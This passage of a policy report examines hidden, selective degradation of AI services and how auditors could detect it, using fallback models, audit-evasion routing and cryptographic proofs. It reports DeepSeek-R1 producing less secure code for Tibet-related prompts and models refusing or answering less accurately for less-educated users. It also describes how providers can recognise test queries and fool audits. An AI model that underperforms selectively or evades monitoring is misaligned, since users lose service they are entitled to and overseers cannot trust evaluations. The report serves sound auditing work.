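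The safeguards also changed. The cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic added before the July relaunch flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August. It made that change on its own platform first, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. Anthropic also now sends flagged biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. A tester who ran the same biology questions through the app in July and September could therefore see a large improvement even though Fable 5's weights had not changed.

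Testers can account for some of this by saving the details of every response. Anthropic's API reports which model answered and the category of each refusal, such as "frontier_llm". Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, also records refusal categories and lets testers choose a fallback model. Checking only for refusals misses some fallback answers, because once a conversation has fallen back, the API can send later turns straight to the fallback model for about an hour without a new refusal. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so evaluators who saved only the answers could attribute Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

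Anthropic's data retention policy created another gap in testing. The company required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to expose its private questions on those terms, so it did not run its verified tests.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

Anthropic announced Fable 5's hidden limits, so we know they are intentional, but no one has independently measured their effect. In other cases, researchers have measured a loss tied to a topic without finding any policy behind it.

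The security company CrowdStrike published one such study in November 2025. The company asked DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese developer, to write programs, and added details about the customer that should not affect the code. Without politically sensitive details, 19% of the programs had severe security flaws. When the prompt placed the customer's industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. The model also refused about 45% of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

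An ordinary coding benchmark would have missed this, since its prompts rarely mention Tibet. A tester who already suspects the topic can check it with a modest number of programs. Generating about 320 with the detail and 320 without it gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% at the 5% significance level. The true rise may be smaller, because this detail stood out among many that CrowdStrike tried.

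CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, which rules out a filter in DeepSeek's online service as the cause, but this does not show that anyone trained the model to write unsafe code for particular customers. CrowdStrike thought this unlikely and suggested that training the model to follow Chinese rules on political speech might have had the side effect of linking these topics to negative behaviour in general, including careless programming. Under either explanation, the same prompts would lead to more flaws in the code, so further tests of the code could improve the estimate of the effect but not establish whether it was intended. Training records or the developer's internal instructions would be better evidence of intent.

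### Weaker answers for some users

A loss can also depend on who is asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 factual questions, each preceded by a short description of the user that varied their education, command of English and country of origin. The models tended to answer less accurately when the user seemed to have less education or weaker English. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of questions from less educated, non-native English speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no description.

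Because the questions stayed the same, the description must have caused the difference, apart from random variation. That is good evidence of an effect in these models, but the gap may be a different size in ordinary use, where most people do not introduce themselves with a paragraph about their schooling. A model could learn the pattern from its training text, or from safety training that rewards caution with people who seem vulnerable, so the result is not evidence that a developer chose to serve these users worse. Anthropic says in the Fable 5 system card that output quality varies by language, which also disadvantages some groups without any rule that singles them out.

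A deliberate rule could produce the same results. Forethought argues that a provider could apply hidden interventions to a demographic group, a political party or one person, and that outsiders would find this very hard to detect. It offers no evidence that any company has done so. A tester can look for such a rule by sending identical questions with different user descriptions, or from accounts with different histories, and comparing the answers item by item. Changing only the descriptions would miss a rule tied to an account or a location. A tester would need a person's own account to detect a rule that applied only to that person.

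## What outside monitors need

The access an outside monitor needs depends on how a loss arises. For example, an old version of the model helps when the developer has changed the weights, but it doesn't help detect a rule that applies only to certain accounts. The table lists five causes of loss and what a monitor would need to find each.

| Cause | What reveals it | Access needed | What stays invisible |
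| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed weights | Paired test against the old version; a shift in log probabilities | Old version or saved answers; log probabilities | Losses in domains nobody tests |
| Serving fault on part of the traffic | Scores grouped by build, route and time; automatic checks for garbled text | Build and route identifiers; many requests from many users | Very rare faults, and faults on routes the monitor never reaches |
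| Changed prompt or default | The same tasks run through the app and the API | Ordinary app accounts; change notices | Settings that the provider switches on only for other users |
| Limit triggered by topic | Matched tasks that need the same skill but differ in topic | A record of every fallback; ideally, the option to turn the limit off | Triggers nobody thinks to test; whether the limit affected a particular answer |
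| Limit triggered by user | Identical tasks sent from different accounts | Accounts of several kinds; volunteers | Rules aimed at one person or at accounts the monitor can't use |

### A fixed reference and a record of changes

To show that a model got worse, a monitor needs an unchanged version to compare it with. Anyone can run an open model's published weights, but only the provider can keep an old version of a closed model available. Even an open model needs more than one reference. *API-TAIL* (2026), which presents a test for services that secretly answer some requests with another model, warns that honest providers serve the same weights in different ways. A test calibrated on only one of them could wrongly flag another as fraudulent. The paper requires a valid test to have a false alarm rate of at most 10% for every honest endpoint in the evaluation.

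Log probabilities let a monitor check cheaply that the reference has not changed, and they reveal changes that don't show in the text. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four open models from that of their 8-bit copies. The classifiers were 49% to 52% accurate, no better than guessing, although similar classifiers had told different models apart about 98% of the time. In March 2025, seven of the 11 services they surveyed returned at least one log probability per token. Anthropic was among the four that returned none. Providers have some reason for caution, because researchers had used a related API feature to reconstruct a model's full output probabilities. Several providers then restricted that feature.

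A monitor also needs to know when to test. If each response carried a build identifier, monitors could group their results by build without knowing what had changed. The identifier would have to change whenever the weights, instructions, filters or routing did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes "configuration drift", in which a company changes any of the last three while keeping the same model, perhaps only for some users or at certain times of day. A short notice should identify which part changed, but it need not reveal the new prompt or the filter's rules.

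The most direct evidence of limits triggered by topic is a record of every fallback. Anthropic's API already reports which model answered. A complete record would also include interventions that keep the same model but weaken it, such as an added instruction or a steering vector. Anthropic objected to visible limits on the grounds that attackers learn from each notice. A provider could partly avoid this problem by publishing monthly counts of interventions by topic, language and type of account. Monitors could then see whether a limit had spread from 0.03% of traffic to 3%, though users could not tell from the counts whether it had affected a particular answer.

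### Test traffic, accounts and pooled results

Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could cheat on known tests. The provider compares each incoming request with stored benchmark questions, sends matches to the advertised model, and sends all other requests to a cheaper one. It could recognise a monitor's fixed hourly prompt in the same way. Monitors can make their traffic look ordinary by rewording tasks, spreading them over the day and mixing them with real work. This costs more, and each reworded question is a new item that the monitor has to run on both versions of the model.

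*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about a company that watched for auditors. Meta tracked the keywords that Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public library of advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found. The regulators saw fewer scams, and Meta avoided the cost of checking all its advertisements.

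To find limits that depend on who the user is, a monitor needs free, paid and business accounts in several countries, some with direct API access and some with access through cloud resellers. Volunteers can supply accounts that a monitor couldn't open itself. For Fable 5, a few volunteers at companies that train language models would have been more useful than thousands of randomly chosen users.

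Outside monitors need far more queries to detect faults that affect only part of the traffic, such as Anthropic's routing error in 2025. Some monitors test gateways, which pass requests on to models from many companies. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a way to estimate what share of a gateway's replies came from a substitute model, by comparing the returned text with a library of known models. The method works only if the library includes the substitute, so it could miss a secretly weakened version of the advertised model.

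Most users can't run enough tests alone, but they can pool their results. About 310 firms, each with 20 different tasks in the same field, would together have the 6,200 items needed to detect a one-point loss at a 10% flip rate. They could keep their prompts private by sharing only the counts of losses and gains.

Pooling reports creates a new weakness, because one auditor may be working for the provider. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) addresses this threat in audits for discrimination. Cryptographic proofs can confirm that the group added up its reports correctly, but not that each report reflects the model's real answers. The paper's defence compares each new report with the same auditor's earlier ones, because an honest auditor's counts should vary only as much as random sampling allows. A colluding auditor who lied consistently from the start might be harder to catch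 this way.

### When the provider can recognise the auditor

More test queries don't help an auditor if the provider recognises all of them. Suppose a provider gives ordinary users a weakened model but sends every test query to the full one. The answers the auditor receives then have the same probabilities as an honest provider's, so any test of those answers will flag the dishonest provider exactly as often as an honest one. A test with a 5% false alarm rate will therefore detect the dishonest provider only 5% of the time, however many queries it uses.

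*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this result for audits of discrimination. In its example, a platform must accept a disadvantaged group at least 80% as often as another group. The platform gives auditors a separate interface, where it can answer differently from its public service. An auditor who sees only that interface can't detect manipulated answers that meet the 80% threshold.

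The proof assumes that the platform knows which queries come from the auditor. If a provider recognises only some tests, the others still provide evidence of the loss, but the measured loss is smaller, as it is when a fault affects only part of the traffic. If the provider recognises nine tests in ten, a 20-point loss appears as a two-point loss.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose checking the platform's data against a second source that the platform doesn't control, such as what ordinary users see on their screens. The two sources don't have to match perfectly. In their experiment, the auditor inferred each person's gender from their name and was right 94.2% of the time, so an honest platform would produce about seven mismatches in 127 cross-checks. With that many checks, the auditor detected manipulation 70% of the time. The platform must not help estimate the normal mismatch rate,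 because it could claim a rate high enough to hide its manipulation.

Other defences are less useful against a hidden loss of ability. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the auditor looks for manipulation by comparing the platform's answers with what it already knows about likely answers. A provider hiding a selective loss can pass this check by sending the auditor the full model's real answers. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) studies what an auditor can guarantee if a platform can't change an answer after giving it. But language models often give different answers to the same question, so an inconsistency is weak evidence of cheating.

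Godinot and colleagues show how few answers a platform may need to falsify. Suppose an audit covers 400 people, 200 in each of two groups, and the gap between the groups' acceptance rates is one percentage point over the limit. Changing two decisions is enough to pass. The auditor can include k check queries whose true answers it already knows. If the platform changes m of its n answers and can't recognise the check queries, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is

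1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

With two changes in 400 and 20 check queries, that is only about 10%.

In the R²esPIR protocol, the platform first answers a much larger set of questions and sends the auditor a digest that commits it to those answers. The auditor then reads some of them by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides which ones it reads. Because the platform doesn't know which answers the auditor will read, it has to falsify many more to be confident of passing. If it falsified 80 in every 400, 20 check queries would expose it about 99% of the time.

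A language model provider that knows it is being audited could still pass by using its full model for every question in the set. Before the audit, the auditor could ask the service some of the same questions through ordinary accounts, then compare the two sets of answers with a paired test. Outside queries can therefore show whether ordinary users get the full model only if the provider mistakes at least some of the queries for ordinary use. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from inside the company.

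### Inspection inside the company

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors check developers' claims about safety and security, using information that companies don't publish. They define four assurance levels. The table gives the parts most relevant to selective degradation, with the researchers' January 2026 estimates of each part's cost and readiness.

| Level | Access | What it could add | Cost | Readiness |
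| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | API access to several versions, with safety classifiers on or off | A direct comparison with and without the classifiers | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| 2 | Some model internals, records and staff interviews | A check that the audited model is the deployed one | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Every model, log and decision, over several years | Continuous monitoring that catches most concealment | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
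| 4 | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Detection of deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for levels 3 and 4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon, and the researchers call the costs very uncertain.

Level 1 may be enough to measure a limit that the company admits to. An auditor who can turn a classifier off can run the same tasks on the same weights with and without it. This provides the unrestricted reference that outsiders lacked for Fable 5, and the auditor doesn't have to guess which tasks trigger the limit. However, the auditor has to trust the company's account of which classifiers exist and what the switch controls. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that level 1 can't detect intentional concealment and even level 2 may miss sophisticated fraud.

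Access to the weights has limits too. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators who can examine a model's internal workings may find harmful abilities that don't show in its replies. They prefer evaluations on the company's premises but consider them not yet feasible, so they recommend remote access protected by secure hardware and legal agreements. Such access would help auditors find knowledge that a developer had suppressed by training. But an auditor who received only the weights would not find Fable 5's hidden limits, because the classifier and its interventions were outside the weights. The auditor also needs the routing rules, the system prompts and any add-ons that the provider loads for particular requests.

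An audit can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues suggest a live certificate that names the model version and settings it covers. The auditor would flag or downgrade it after a material change, but Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has agreed on what counts as material. The audits they propose concentrate on safety and security risks, so a loss of skill in tax law would probably fall outside most of them.

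### Proof of which model ran

Technical proof could replace some of this trust. One approach uses a secure chip that isolates a program and signs a statement of what it has loaded. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), an open-source server inside such a protected environment computes a short fingerprint, called a digest, of a company's secret weights. An auditing program in a similar environment tests the weights and links the scores to the digest. A customer can then confirm that the service uses the weights that produced those scores, without seeing the weights themselves.

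In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) estimates that running models on secure hardware is roughly two to three years away. The hardware is already in commercial use, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any such protection for their models. By Ansari's estimate, certificates that tie each output to its input and weights need five to ten years of research, as do zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the weights. Ansari also finds that no current mechanism is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the service itself.

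*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a newer proof system that may shorten that timetable. The provider publishes a code, called a commitment, that fixes the model's weights, hidden prompts and sampling rules without revealing them. After each response, the provider proves that a random sample of the calculations matches the commitment. Song argues that a signed receipt can't replace this proof, because it comes from the provider, whose cheating the customer wants to detect. Secure hardware is another option, but it requires trust in the chip maker.

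Proving one response from a 0.6-billion-parameter model took about 450 seconds of GPU time, but checking a proof takes milliseconds. Leading commercial models are far larger, so proving every response would take too much computation for now. A provider could instead prove a random selection of responses, if it could not predict which ones customers would ask about.

Under the default settings, a provider can also skip just under half the computation, or replace just under half the generated tokens, and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to 10% raises the number of sampled calculations from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work needed for a proof by about 6.6. Song designed the system to catch providers that save money by using a smaller model or fewer bits. A steering vector saves no money and directly alters only a small part of the calculation, so a provider using one could probably pass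 even at the stricter setting. The system's first version does not cover external classifiers.

Proof of which model ran would be strong evidence against a secret swap of the whole model. It would also expose a changed system prompt, because the provider would have to publish a new commitment. But a commitment can include a hidden instruction to answer some topics less fully, and the proof would then confirm that the provider had followed that instruction.

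### Pledges, guidance and safe harbours

Forethought proposes two measures that companies could adopt immediately. The first is a pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers under certain conditions. Employees who discovered a violation would have a recognised reason to blow the whistle. The second is a "system spec", which would make promises about the prompts, classifiers and other software around the model, as documents such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude do about the model itself.

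Forethought admits that such pledges give "rather weak" protection and wants third parties to verify them eventually. A ban on undisclosed interventions would not clearly have covered Fable 5, since Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in its system card. Forethought therefore asks companies to disclose interventions prominently. Even a prominent general warning leaves users unsure which answers were affected. A pledge to mark every affected response would protect them better, though a company worried about attackers would probably resist making it.

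Outside testers also need common methods. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends scoring every version by the same criteria, testing under realistic conditions, using enough items and keeping questions or answers private. It also says that measuring the most a model can do may require adjusting prompts to reduce refusals. A monitor looking for regressions should also run the original prompts, because new refusals may be the loss that users experience. The guidance excludes tests of safeguards and AI agents, so it does not cover fallbacks or Toloka's business workflows.

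Testing under ordinary-looking accounts may break a provider's terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where many speakers called for safe harbours to protect good-faith evaluators. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council noted that existing protections for security research may not cover tests for bias or other harmful outputs. Monitoring for lost abilities could also be left unprotected. Besides a legal safe harbour, evaluators would need providers to promise not to suspend their accounts, since a suspension would end a test even if the evaluator were protected from lawsuits.

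The main objection to protecting evaluators is that attackers could claim to be evaluators. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only those who follow established good practice. That seems reasonable, but if evaluators had to register their accounts in advance, the provider could recognise them. They could instead register with an independent body that would reveal their identities only in a dispute.

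Developers also have reasons to limit access. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says assessors should receive only the minimum information they need and should first show that they can protect it. It also says weights and training data should stay secret, and warns that detailed descriptions of safeguards could help attackers. These are good arguments against publishing a classifier's rules, but much weaker ones against sharing build identifiers or monthly fallback counts, which reveal little about how a safeguard works. The Forum also acknowledges that a review at one point in time may miss later degradation.

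Secure test environments might satisfy both companies and outside monitors. Brundage and colleagues want environments that protect the company's secrets and prevent the company from observing the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such arrangement, but only with small systems that were not in public use.

### What the law requires

None of the three main laws on advanced models expressly requires a provider to tell users about every change to a service, or about limits that apply only to certain topics or users.

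California's SB 53 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025) requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers can decide when a modification is substantial, as long as they publish how they decide. A new system prompt, a lower default effort or a serving fault would probably not qualify. Developers must list the languages the model supports in the report, but they don't have to include how well it performs in each.

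The report must also include any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses". That phrase most naturally means terms that bind every customer, such as a ban on building weapons. Giving weaker answers to a few flagged requests is not clearly a restriction on use, and a rule aimed at particular users is not generally applicable. Anthropic's paragraph in the Fable 5 system card therefore probably went beyond what the law requires.

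SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it forbids large developers from making such statements about their own safety frameworks. A false claim that a model answers tax questions as well as before would not normally fall under either rule. The law also protects whistleblowers who report violations of it or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. It might not protect an employee who revealed a hidden limit on a model's abilities that posed no such danger, which weakens Forethought's plan to rely on whistleblowers.

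New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same approach. It requires a transparency report for a new or substantially modified model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The New York State Senate's published text also has a section on rulemaking authority, so more detailed duties could follow.

Companies that only host or use models developed by others are not frontier developers under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A gateway that secretly substituted a cheaper model would therefore have no duty under the act to report the substitution.

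The EU AI Act comes closer to a duty of notice. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date documentation that helps businesses building those models into their own products understand the models' capabilities and limitations. A provider that left out a known, deliberate limit might breach that duty, but the act does not explicitly require providers to disclose such limits. It also does not require them to tell ordinary users each time a prompt, default or classifier changes.

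The act's extra duties for models with systemic risk depend on a training compute threshold, and Ansari notes that this threshold does not reflect how providers run a model after training. The accompanying voluntary code of practice requires valid and reproducible evaluations of these models, but those evaluations concern systemic risks, and the loss of a skill in one ordinary domain would rarely be one.
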